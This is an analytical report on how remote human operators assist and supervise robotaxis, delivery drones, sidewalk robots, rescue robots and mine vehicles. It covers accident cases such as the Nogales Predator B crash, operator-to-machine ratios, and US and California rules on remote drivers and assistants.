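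Aurora's shifts are the longest, although its staff get three or four days off each week. Interiano writes that they are trained to manage fatigue and can take time off for it. May Mobility schedules the most frequent breaks and asks its agents before each shift whether they are well rested. Without error rates for different times of day, we can't tell which arrangement works best.

Night work is hard to avoid for a service that runs around the clock. Waymo has about half of its agents in the Philippines, where it is early afternoon when the night shift begins in California. These agents could cover American nights during their own daytime, though Waymo doesn't say whether it schedules them this way. The Event Response Team works only in the United States, so some of the people who handle the most serious cases have to work at night.

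Companies also depend on agents to admit when they are tired. Aurora promises not to punish anyone who reports fatigue, and May Mobility says that removing a tired agent from active work is not a disciplinary measure. Tesla lets operators stop if they report symptoms, but it immediately removes them from duty for "drowsy or fatigued driving" and may dismiss them. The threat could make an operator more careful to rest before a shift, or more reluctant to admit being tired during one.

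Waymo tries to limit fatigue by keeping sessions short and letting agents log out easily. That should work well on a normal day. But during a surge, every agent who takes a break makes the queue longer for the rest, so those who most need a break may find it hard to take one.

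## Drones: control passed between stations and one pilot for many aircraft

Unlike Waymo's cars, which could stand still while they waited for help during the San Francisco blackout, a drone in the air can't wait for long. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay up, and one that hovers on rotors drains its battery. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a drone will do without instructions. Usually it hovers for a while, flies back or lands.

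A drone can hover for only minutes. Flying back requires working navigation and enough battery, and landing on the spot could put the drone on a road. The options also depend on the aircraft. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Alphabet's delivery company Wing has a 15-pound drone with wings for cruising and electric motors for vertical take-off and landing. Its competitor Zipline has a fixed-wing model that can't land vertically. A launcher sends it into the air, a wire catches it when it returns, and it has a parachute for emergencies (FAA, 2026).

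### The crash near Nogales

A much larger drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 after its pilot moved control from one console to another. The Predator B, which has a 66-foot wingspan, was patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes two nearly identical consoles in the control station. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second.

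Both consoles had a "condition lever", but its function depended on which console was flying the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

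The camera console's lever was usually in the middle, which was harmless as long as the other console was flying.

The consoles had frozen twice before take-off that evening, and a log listed 16 freezes since December. At about 3:30 a.m. the first console froze again. The agent left the second console, and the pilot took control there at 03:32:57 without first moving the lever forward. The lever was in its middle position, which now closed the fuel valve, so the engine stopped.

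### Two minutes to find the fault

Four seconds after the transfer, an engine-out warning appeared on a screen crowded with other information. The system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had failed. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) adds that the second console's upper screen wasn't showing engine data, because camera operators don't normally use it. The pilot could tell the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The technician recalled him saying the second console had frozen too.

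The crew then switched off the ground transmitter to start the drone's lost-link routine, in which it climbs and follows a set route until contact returns. This would have been sensible if both consoles had frozen, but the second one was working. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine from it if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

Without engine power, the drone couldn't climb. It sank below the radio's line of sight, so the crew couldn't restore the connection. To save its battery, it had also shut down its backup satellite link and the transponder that showed air traffic controllers its position. Its automatic ignition wouldn't work without the satellite system. The drone hit the ground at about 3:50 a.m., within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

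The recorded data stop two minutes and six seconds after the transfer, presumably when the crew switched off the transmitter. Being told the cause of a problem seemed to help the operators in Scholtz and colleagues' field trials, but the Predator's crew missed the stated cause among the other warnings.

### Matching the controls before a transfer

The pilot unintentionally stopped the engine when he moved to another seat, because the position of the lever there became a command as soon as its console took control. A better view of the desert wouldn't have helped him, because he had misunderstood the state of his own controls. By his account, the change from one pilot to another half an hour earlier had gone normally.

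The checklist for a frozen console was meant to prevent this. Its five items were to turn on the stability system, set the ignition to "hot", and match three engine and propeller controls to those on the other console. The pilot said he had checked the first two, which each have one correct setting, but he didn't match the other three controls, which required comparing the consoles. The checklist also called for pilots in both seats, ready to switch back. CBP's procedure was for the technician to act as co-pilot, but the pilot made the switch alone, without the checklist. He later said he had been in a hurry.

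He was also poorly prepared for this aircraft. He had flown the earlier Predator A for 519 hours, but its console has no condition lever to match. He had only 27 hours on the Predator B and had not completed the training modules on handovers, on the ground or in the air. CBP had allowed him to fly only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in another building. The pilot phoned him, and when the instructor arrived he said the controls were in the wrong positions, but by then the link had been lost.

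The NTSB gave the unused checklist and the missing instructor as the probable cause, with the repeated freezes, inadequate maintenance and CBP's weak oversight as contributing factors. An earlier incident suggests that the console's design deserves more of the blame. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar drone, operated by the US Coast Guard, shut down after its crew switched operating positions, though they were able to restart it. The two cases show that the mistake was easy to repeat, and a pilot facing a frozen screen is particularly likely to skip a checklist. The NTSB doesn't say how many transfers went well, so we can't tell from these cases how often they fail.

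One proposal after the crash was to block a transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles disagreed. The NTSB couldn't judge how well this worked, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details. Such a block doesn't depend on the pilot's memory, but it could delay the pilot in an emergency unless the console shows which lever is wrong. Another approach, known in control engineering as bumpless transfer, keeps the machine's current settings until the new operator deliberately changes one. The drawback is that a lever's position may then not match what the engine is doing.

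Remote driving can produce the same kind of mismatch. If the steering wheel at the workstation is turned left while the car's wheels point straight ahead, the car could swerve when the operator connects. Tesla requires direct control to begin from a standstill, which gives its operators a chance to notice the mismatch before the car moves.

### What the pilot of a delivery drone can do

Delivery drone pilots have less to set incorrectly because software does nearly all the flying. Wing has opened remote operations centres in Palo Alto and the Dallas area, where each pilot oversees several flights at once. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) exempts some of Wing's flights from the usual rules for small drones. Under the waiver, the company plans each route in advance and the drone follows it automatically. Manual flight is allowed "as necessary", but the waiver doesn't define when that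 is.

According to an FAA exemption document, pilots at UPS Flight Forward, another delivery company, can give an aircraft four commands: hold, reverse course, resume, and make an emergency landing. The pilot chooses the manoeuvre and the software carries it out. Under Shi and colleagues' test, this would probably be remote assistance. Yet the FAA calls this person the pilot in command, even though their control over the aircraft is much like a Waymo agent's control over a car.

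Wing's waiver leaves several interventions to software:

- A geofence, or virtual boundary, keeps the drone inside its permitted area.
- If the drone loses its link, it follows a set route to regain it, then a fallback procedure from Wing's application.
- If the main control system fails, a separate flight termination system on each drone has to bring it down safely within the permitted area.

The control station must also alert the pilot to a lost link or a drone leaving its area. The provision on alerts doesn't require the station to rank them by urgency, which the NTSB recommended after Nogales, though Wing's application may provide for it. Ranking would matter even more with many drones on one screen.

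Software also helps keep drones apart. In 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline to fly in the same airspace near Dallas, using a traffic-management system through which companies share their planned flights (FAA, 2024). However, an earlier authorisation for Zipline made its pilots responsible for steering well clear of other drones and crewed aircraft, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. Pilots who can't see the sky around a drone can meet that duty only if the system detects other aircraft and warns them in time.

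### How many drones one pilot oversees

Companies and regulators report ratios from 3 to 100 aircraft per person, but for very different kinds of flight. A presentation by Zipline (2026) lists a 1:100 ratio among the company's "key enabling approvals". The slide also mentions Arkansas and Texas, so the approval is probably American. The police figure comes from *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, in which Player and Stoltz, of the drone maker Skydio, describe an FAA approval from September 2025. *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous Flight* (Weitering, 2026) reports on a simulation by NASA and the air taxi developer Wisk.

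| Operator | Aircraft per person | What the figure applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | Up to 100 | Flights under the 2025 waiver, with observers watching the airspace; no paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight |
| Zipline | 100 | An approval listed by the company |
| Las Vegas police | Up to 4 | Skydio X10 drones |
| Wisk | 3 | Simulated autonomous aircraft in controlled airspace |

Wing's figure therefore doesn't apply to its ordinary deliveries, which it makes under separate approvals. FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2026), on Wing's plans for Houston, doesn't give the ratio for those deliveries either, but its figures can be used to estimate how many pilots Wing would need. Wing could open up to 75 bases there, each with up to 24 drones and 400 deliveries a day, for a total of up to 30,000 deliveries a day, or 2,000 an hour over a 15-hour day. If each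 flight lasted ten minutes, about 333 drones would be in the air at once on average. Wing would then need 4 pilots on duty if each oversaw 100 drones, or 17 if each oversaw 20.

A legal limit of 100 drones per pilot isn't evidence that one person can manage that many when something goes wrong. Zipline reports more than 2.3 million flights without an injury, which is good evidence for the safety of the whole system. That record is statistically consistent with a true rate of zero to about 1.3 injuries per million flights. The presentation doesn't include figures for how often pilots intervened, so it is unclear how much the record depends on them.

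### Flying one drone by hand

Fan-out falls close to one when a pilot steers a drone by hand, as it does in remote driving. Participants in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment adjusted the drones' plans instead of steering one while the others flew on, so the experiment doesn't settle whether manual control is still a safe backup when one pilot supervises several drones.

The risk that a second drone will need help while the pilot is flying one by hand grows with the number of drones. Suppose each drone needs the pilot's attention once every ten flying hours, at random times, and the pilot spends three minutes flying one by hand. With four drones, the chance that another needs help during those three minutes is about 1.5%. With 100 drones, it is about 39%. If each drone needed help only once every 100 hours, the chance with 100 drones would drop to about 5%. This calculation is rough and the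 rates are hypothetical, but it suggests that manual control is practical with large groups only if the drones rarely need it.

The assumption of random timing also fails when one event affects every drone, as the blackout did with Waymo's cars. If a sudden storm left 100 drones each needing 30 seconds of the pilot's help, the last would wait almost 50 minutes, and a small battery-powered drone may not be able to fly that long. With that many drones per pilot, the software must be able to land every drone safely without the pilot.

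### Part 108

In the United States, a drone pilot must normally be able to see the aircraft. Companies that fly drones beyond the pilot's sight need waivers or exemptions like Wing's. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace many of these individual permissions with standard rules for such flights.

The FAA had not published its final Part 108 rule by 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). It published the proposed rule on 7 August 2025, and Congress had given it 16 months from then to finish, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. The final text has been with the White House's regulatory review office since 10 July.

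Under the proposal described in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, companies would need an operating certificate for higher-risk drone operations. At these companies, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training, while flight coordinators would oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The proposal sets no general limit on the number of drones per coordinator, but the FAA would judge plans to fly several at once case by case.

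The new title somewhat resembles the renaming in Koopman's thought experiment, but the proposal would also change the job. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry groups warned that it would effectively rule out direct manual control, because coordinators would give only high-level commands through automated systems. Operators who rely on flying by hand would lose a way to rescue a drone when its software can't handle a situation.

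Large delivery fleets may lose little by removing manual controls. A coordinator who takes over one of 100 drones probably hasn't been watching it, and has to steer it using delayed video while the other 99 go unattended. Removing the controls also means nobody can set them wrongly, as happened at Nogales. The case for keeping them is stronger when one person flies one drone, for instance to inspect a damaged bridge, because that person has followed the flight from the start.

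The most disputed part of the proposal is who gives way when a drone and a crewed aircraft meet. Drones would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. But in some areas, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast would have to give way to the drone, although its pilot may struggle to spot something so small. A flight coordinator could do little to help, since an aircraft that doesn't broadcast may never appear on the coordinator's screen. The FAA reopened public comments on the right-of-way rules in January 2026.

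Part 108 would also produce better safety data than the federal crash reports for robotaxis. Operators would have to report every drone's flight hours, as well as losses of control or communication, unplanned landings and any damage above $500. The FAA could then calculate the rate of these events per flight hour. But the fact sheet doesn't list routine interventions among the reports, so the agency might still not learn how often coordinators step in successfully.

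## Delivery robots and robots in fields, mines and disaster sites

A delivery robot on the pavement can stop and wait for help, which a drone can't do for long. It also weighs far less than a car, so an operator's mistake is less likely to kill anyone. Both facts made it practical for some companies to have people drive the robots remotely at first and switch to software later.

### When a person steps in

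Serve Robotics ended 2025 with more than 2,000 delivery robots, and its newest model can reach 11 mph. According to the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, remote supervisors watch the fleet over video and help at some road crossings or when a robot can't get through. If a robot is damaged or its battery runs out, someone nearby fetches it.

In some areas, Serve's robots drive without anyone overseeing their movement, so one supervisor can handle several deliveries at once. But supervisors can apparently do more than advise. Serve buys "remote piloting services" from outside companies, some of them abroad, and its robots stop automatically if a supervisor's command risks a collision. The automatic stop suggests shared control, but it could also describe a robot stopping instead of following a suggested path.

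Serve says human support helps most with "high consequence safety-critical decisions", but also that robots relying mainly on human oversight can't be as safe as possible, because people make mistakes. These claims are compatible if a supervisor decides when to cross and the robot avoids collisions. But emergency braking, which protects people from the robot, doesn't protect the robot from an approaching car once a supervisor has sent it into the road.

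Serve also cites mobile networks as a reason to rely less on people. Alliance of CEOs' *Serve Robotics’ new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots don’t require human assist* quotes the company's argument that anyone who depends on remote operation for safety needs a completely reliable mobile connection.

Coco Robotics launched with piloted robots and used them to train its software. It did so because earlier companies had spent years and billions of dollars on autonomy without any major deployments, its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Auto Futures. *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Coco was still using remote pilots in Los Angeles and Chicago in April 2025, and that they took control in places such as busy junctions and construction zones.

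In February 2026, Coco Robotics (2026) presented its new model, Coco 2, as a shift from human guidance to "full autonomy". The robot can travel at up to 13 mph on streets and in bike lanes, according to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026). The company clearly intends to reduce the share of remote driving, but its announcement gives no figure for how often people still step in. Less than four weeks after the launch, an operator chose a route for a Coco robot in Chicago, with poor results.

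Starship Technologies has the most experience with crossings. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries* reports that its fleet of more than 3,000 robots crosses more than 125,000 roads a day "without active human supervision". A robot that gets stuck can still send a request for a remote operator to guide it, according to DustBot's *How Starship Technologies Built the World's Largest Delivery Robot Fleet*. "Guide" could mean either advising the robot or driving it.

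Starship has a clear reason to keep people out of ordinary crossings. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) gives a total distance of 22 million kilometres, and the fleet has made about 200 million crossings, or one every 110 metres. At a walking pace of 3 mph, a robot would reach a new crossing about every 80 seconds. If a person spent 20 seconds checking each one, the fan-out formula would allow at most five robots per person. The crossings may also get harder, because Starship Technologies (2026) announced in June 2026 that it would wind down its service on American university campuses and concentrate on city deliveries.

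### Two bus shelters in Chicago

On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot went through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago. Two days later, a Coco robot hit another shelter a few neighbourhoods away. Nobody was hurt. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) gives both companies' explanations, and only Coco's involves a remote operator's decision.

Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, said that dull light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and that the operator had chosen to go through the shelter to get around a post. He didn't say whether the operator steered the robot or gave it a path. Either way, the robot couldn't reject the mistake because it hadn't detected the glass. The Waymo car in Austin had a similar weakness when it relied on an agent for information about the school bus's signals. But the Coco operator could have expected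 glass without seeing it, because people know that bus shelters usually have glass walls.

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had failed at once but didn't identify them. He compared the robot's sensors to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice normally covers the holes in another. That works only if the sensors have different weaknesses. Cameras and lidar both use light, so both can miss clear glass. Serve also lists ultrasonic sensors among its equipment, and these use sound, which doesn't pass through glass as light does. If an ultrasonic sensor was among the three that failed, the transparency of the glass can't be the whole explanation.

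Serve responded by changing its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. Coco gave its operators more training and told them never to send a robot through a shelter, however clear the way looks. A software block around mapped shelters would be more dependable than a rule people have to remember. It could stop both an operator and the robot's own planner, but it wouldn't help with glass that isn't on the map.

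Serve had written in its annual report earlier that month that it had had no material safety incidents. In the same report, it warned that robots may block pavements or kerb ramps for people who use wheelchairs or canes, and that incidents between delivery robots and disabled people have led some places to ban or restrict the machines. A robot that stops to wait for advice may therefore avoid a collision but still block a wheelchair user's path.

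It isn't always clear whether an operator was involved in an incident. In late February 2026, a Coco robot ran into a garden in Los Angeles, according to Robotics 24/7's *Coco Robotics launches Coco 2 autonomous robots for urban deliveries*. The homeowner said it caught her fence in its wheel, uprooted plants and drove off with the fence attached. Coco had not commented when the story first appeared. The operator or software driving the robot seems not to have noticed the fence, or not to have known how to respond.

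### Rescue robots and the time spent looking around

Researchers studied this lack of awareness of a robot's condition and surroundings long before delivery robots became common. Yanco and Drury (2004), in *Where am I?*, observed people operating search and rescue robots they couldn't see directly. Operators spent an average of 30% of their time only on gaining or keeping situation awareness. They knew less about the space behind the robot than about the front and sides, had trouble keeping track when the robot was in its autonomous mode, and didn't use the maps it generated automatically.

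The 30% is a share of the whole task, not just the takeover, and includes time after the operator had become familiar with the robot. A remote driver who has followed a machine from the start may therefore still need to stop and look around repeatedly. The figure probably wouldn't apply to a robotaxi, which has more cameras and usually travels on mapped streets. But it suggests that estimates of operators' workload should include time when they are sending no commands.

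In *LASSOing HRI*, Drury, Keyes and Yanco later compared two ways of showing a rescue robot's surroundings. Eight people with search and rescue experience each used two robots, one with a screen built around a 3D map and the other around video. They had 25 minutes to search a mock disaster site of about 2,000 square feet for victims. Then, without warning, they were given five minutes to return to a place they had seen before.

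Participants talked aloud while they worked. The researchers sorted 100 remarks from the map condition and 92 from the video condition by whether they showed good or poor awareness. A remark could count in more than one category.

| What the operator was aware of | Map: good / poor | Video: good / poor |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 15% / 18% | 14% / 14% |
| What the robot was doing | 6% / 3% | 15% / 1% |
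| Immediate surroundings | 12% / 21% | 29% / 24% |
| The robot's condition and mode | 2% / 6% | 1% / 10% |

The researchers concluded that the map was better for the robot's location and condition, while video was better for its surroundings and activity. Only the difference in activity was statistically significant. The map's advantage for the robot's condition was two good remarks against one. The video robot also had lights and a rear camera, which the map robot lacked, and blocks from the 3D map sometimes covered the map robot's video. The results support using clear video to notice whether a robot is moving, but they are weak evidence against maps.

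### When the robot refuses to move

The robot's "safe" mode confused some participants in the experiment by Drury and colleagues. Much like Serve's automatic braking, it slowed and stopped the robot before a collision. One operator didn't understand that an obstacle was preventing a right turn, because nothing appeared to be touching the robot. Another insisted that the robot could fit through a hole, unaware that safe mode was stopping it.

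With shared control, the screen has to show that the software has intervened and which obstacle made it do so. Otherwise the operator may keep repeating the command, or switch off the protection to get the robot moving. Coloured warnings around the robot helped some participants work out why it had stopped.

In *Rescuing Interfaces*, Yanco and Drury followed teams from 2002 to 2004 at an annual rescue contest in which robots searched mock collapsed buildings for mannequins. One operator drove for several minutes with the camera pointing off-centre because nothing on the screen showed its direction. The operator's team added camera-angle indicators the next year.

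In 2002 the organisers awarded extra points when different robots found different victims, hoping that teams would search with several at once. But operators sent one robot to find a victim and then switched to another. The organisers dropped the rule. One team's operator did trust a robot to avoid obstacles, and so could let it travel to a chosen point by itself while instructing a second robot. By 2004 that team had moved back towards driving a single robot by hand.

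In *Applying CSCW and HCI Techniques to Human-Robot Interaction*, Drury, Scholtz and Yanco traced every critical incident they analysed at two rescue competitions to a lack of awareness. The operators had built the robots themselves, so ordinary rescue workers would probably have had at least as much difficulty. But the category is broad, which partly explains why it covered every incident. When a robot hits a wall, for example, an observer can nearly always say afterwards that the operator wasn't sufficiently aware of the wall.

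Letting the robot do more of the driving can help. In *I call shotgun!* (2004), novices got the best results when a search robot drove itself and they concentrated on the search, giving only occasional directions. This seems to conflict with the trouble that Yanco and Drury's operators had in autonomous mode. Both findings could be right, because autonomy can free a person's attention but also leave them less aware of what the robot is doing. The participants and robots also differed, so the studies don't show how much each effect matters.

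### One person and several robots underground

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency, made this division of work almost unavoidable. In the 2021 final, one person supervised each team's robots as they searched underground, where rock and bends in the passages block radio signals. A supervisor can't steer a robot that is out of contact, so the robot has to explore by itself or return to where the signal works.

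Robinson et al. (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, adapted the challenge for 16 real search missions, some with an operator who could direct the robots and others with no human input. One operator explained stepping in after a walking robot had gone down and another robot was making slow progress with time running out. Another operator regretted not noticing a third section of the course sooner, because the best plan would have been to send a robot there first.

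That second decision was about where to use a robot, and required no steering. A person can make such a decision from a map a few seconds old and send it in one short message, and the robot can then carry on if the link breaks. Rescuing a fallen robot by manual remote control needs a much better connection and takes the operator's attention away from the rest of the team.

Operators also intervened for reasons unrelated to the robots' needs. One mentioned being in a worse mood than the day before because of robot troubles. After watching the fully autonomous missions, operators pointed to moments when they would have acted differently. Those remarks could help find possible improvements, but they don't prove that intervening would have helped, since nobody could replay the same mission with the other choice.

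### Tractors and mine trucks

A driverless tractor in a field moves more slowly than a robotaxi, has fewer people nearby, and usually blocks nobody when it stops. The main drawback of a stop is that someone may have to travel to the tractor. Suppose it stops because its software has mistaken a large weed for an animal, and the farmer is 40 minutes away. If the tractor sends a picture and the farmer replies that it can continue, that could save an 80-minute round trip, even if the picture takes a minute to arrive over a weak rural connection.

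Direct control would be harder over the same connection. At 5 mph, a tractor moves 2.2 metres during a one-second round trip. A remote driver could edge it away from a ditch by moving a little and waiting for the next picture, but couldn't easily keep it in line with rows of crops. There are also few people around, but a worker crouching in tall crops may be hidden from both the cameras and the operator, so mistakenly telling the tractor to go ahead could be as dangerous as doing so on a street.

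A low speed limit does less to make mine trucks safe because they are so heavy. A loaded 400-tonne truck moving at 10 mph has as much energy as a two-tonne car at about 140 mph. Tesla's 10 mph cap makes most crashes with a car minor, but a mine truck under the same cap could still crush a pickup. Mines therefore have to keep people and small vehicles out of the trucks' way.

A mine can support remote driving more easily than a city can because it controls its roads, decides who enters them, and can install its own radio masts along the routes. Remote driving is therefore more practical than the size of the trucks might suggest, particularly for moving one stuck truck after everyone has cleared the area. The operator still needs to know whether the edge of the road is firm, which video may not show.

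### What makes direct control workable

Whether a person can drive a machine directly depends on more than speed and delay. The table gives typical conditions, but individual sites can differ.

| Machine | Speed when driven remotely | People nearby | Can it stop and wait? | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck robotaxi | Walking pace or a little faster | Often many | Yes, unless it is in a dangerous place | Public mobile network |
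| Pavement robot | Usually slow | Many, often very close | Yes, if people can get past | Public mobile network |
| Rescue robot | Slow | Few, but some may be trapped | Usually | Breaks often underground |
| Tractor | Slow | Few | Usually | May be weak |
| Mine truck | Slow during a rescue | Few if the mine clears the area | Usually | The mine can build its own |

A robot's ability to stop safely matters most, because it lets the operator move the robot a little, wait to see the result, and then move it again. It also limits the harm if the link is lost. If the robot can stop safely, even a long delay may only slow the job.

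But these conditions don't help an operator who misreads the scene. Coco's robot could have stopped in front of the bus shelter, but its operator chose to continue. Nothing suggests that a slow connection caused the crash.

The conditions can also change during one delivery. Motional reports a round-trip delay of 0.38 seconds for its cars. In that time, a robot covers half a metre at a walking pace of 3 mph and 2.2 metres at 13 mph. If the connection fails on a wide pavement, the robot can stop and pedestrians can walk around it, but if it stops in a bike lane, the next cyclist may have to swerve into traffic. A company could reasonably let its operators drive a robot on the pavement but only advise it once it enters the street.

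## Laws and standards for remote operators

Traffic laws were long written for drivers who sat in the vehicle, within reach of the local police. When the operator is elsewhere, lawmakers have to decide whether that person is legally a driver, where they may work, what licence and training they need, how much delay in the connection to allow, and who pays if something goes wrong. Governments have answered these questions differently, and in the United States most of the rules so far come from individual states.

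### The Senate inquiry and Waymo's overseas staff

Senator Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told him that some of the company's remote agents work abroad (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

The inquiry's report, published on 31 March, found that all seven companies refused to say how often their operators step in. It also found that latency varied widely among the companies, and that the school bus case in Austin cast doubt on their assurances that a vehicle would ignore dangerous advice. According to the report, only Waymo uses overseas operators, and only Waymo has a substantial share of operators without a US driving licence. About half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines and hold local licences.

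Markey's office objects to the use of remote agents overseas because distance makes delays and dropped connections more likely, foreign law may govern data security, and a foreign licence doesn't show that an agent knows American road rules. The argument about delay is the weakest, because the extra network delay is small compared with the time an agent takes to answer. The security concern is reasonable, but the office's report cites no breach at Waymo's overseas centres.

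The argument about road rules is better, but a US licence doesn't ensure that an agent knows the rules where the car is driving. States issue licences and set many of their own traffic rules, and an agent in Michigan may be advising a car in Texas. In Austin, an agent in Michigan gave a car the wrong answer. Testing all agents on the rules of the cities they serve would address the problem more directly.

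A licence also shows that someone can physically drive, which an adviser doesn't need to do. Motional employs a few agents who could not get a licence because of a physical disability but who may be fully able to judge whether a lane is closed. The case for requiring a full licence is much stronger for someone who steers and brakes a car remotely.

### Federal proposals

Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote assistance. In his letter, he concedes that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He also promised a bill with reporting requirements and standards for latency and for operators' location and qualifications. He does not appear to have introduced it by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the bill would probably have to wait for the next Congress.

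Senator Markey's earlier AV Safety Data Act is a separate bill, which his office announced on 29 January, before the inquiry began (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). It would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. This would supply some of the figures missing from federal crash reports, but would not necessarily show how often an operator had helped a car.

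NHTSA has concentrated on driverless vehicles that get in the way of emergency crews. It wrote to developers on 8 July 2026, and its announcement described a "clear pattern" of interference (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. The complaint is mainly about how the vehicles behave, but it bears on remote support because a firefighter facing an empty car needs to reach someone who can get it moved. Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which supporters say would set nationwide standards to keep driverless vehicles from impeding emergency work (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

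Federal rules for remote assistance are at an earlier stage. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the government is revising its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017 and has opened a public docket that covers remote assistance. Such guidance is not binding. According to Smart Cities Dive, a draft House bill would stop states from regulating automated vehicles that have a safety case on file with NHTSA, though it might leave room for rules on vehicles already in use. A safety case is a company's structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe.

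### California's rules for drivers and assistants

California has the most detailed American rules. Its older regulations had one category, "remote operator", and required these operators to hold the proper class of licence for the vehicle, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. On 28 April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations with two categories, remote driver and remote assistant, which largely follow SAE's 2021 definitions. The DMV's version adds that an assistant can set the vehicle a new goal or tell it to reach a minimal risk condition.

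The table compares the duties in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The article's definitions also apply to commercial services.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for three years | Valid |
| State permit | Yes, and the company must name the driver to the DMV | No |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
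| Training | Certification for each type of task | Certification for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must assess the risk and explain how it reduces it | No requirement |
| Emergencies | Must be able to immobilise the vehicle and must obey police commands | The same |

Limiting the fatigue rule to drivers is hard to justify, because a tired adviser can also misread a school bus's signals. Aurora's remote staff, who only advise, work 12-hour shifts. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also follow the limits for ordinary truck drivers, which allow 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period.

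The jobs of remote driver and remote assistant are more alike in an emergency. Both must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its path, and to let an emergency official move it or have it move as the official directs. An assistant in California must therefore be able to do more than give advice that the automated driving system (ADS) does not have to follow. Wolf and colleagues would classify an order to stop as "remote intervention".

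California sets no maximum latency for either job. But before testing or deploying driverless vehicles, a company must state in its safety case the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant, and describe how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. Aurora and Tesla, which gave Markey neither figure, would have to give both to the DMV. This approach is sensible while nobody knows how much delay makes advice dangerous, provided the DMV has the expertise to challenge weak evidence.

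Since 1 July 2026, the state has required companies running light driverless vehicles to answer a dedicated line for emergency crews within 30 seconds. Waymo took far longer than that to answer its line during the San Francisco blackout. The person who answers must also have situation awareness of the vehicle, which is hard for someone who has only just connected to it. Companies also have two minutes to direct their fleets out of an area that emergency officials have closed.

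### What the distinction leaves out of the records

California no longer requires disengagement reports, which researchers have used to study why automated cars need help. Companies instead report measures such as hard braking and "vehicle immobilizations". *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the California Assembly Transportation Committee's background paper for a June hearing, defines an immobilization as a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, either at the scene or remotely.

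Under the new definition, a car that moves off after a remote assistant's answer doesn't count as an immobilisation, however long it blocked the lane. At most about 64 of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo's cars made in the San Francisco blackout would have counted. The reports will be useful for finding the worst failures, but they won't show how much the cars depend on remote advice.

The same distinction affects who gets a traffic citation. When the ADS is driving, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. If a Waymo car passed a school bus in California because an agent gave it a wrong answer, the notice would go to Waymo, not the agent. The committee notes that the rules specify no penalty for a notice. During remote driving, the ADS may not be performing the driving task. The regulations define the driver at such times as whoever drives or physically controls the vehicle,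 which presumably includes a remote driver.

### SB 1246

The DMV told the committee that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so under the April regulations both remote drivers and assistants could work abroad. From 1 July 2028, a new state law, SB 1246, will require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). The law doesn't require this of assistants, so Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines as long as they don't drive.

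An earlier version of California's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* would have ended that arrangement by requiring assistants, as well as drivers, to be in the United States and hold a California licence. It would also have required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. Waymo, which had 3,000 cars in February, would have needed at least 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70.

The libertarian Reason Foundation objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on two very different jobs. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* also called the California licence requirement arbitrary. The final law's rules on location and licences largely meet the first objection. A fixed ratio would have been a poor rule because fleets differ in how much help their cars need.

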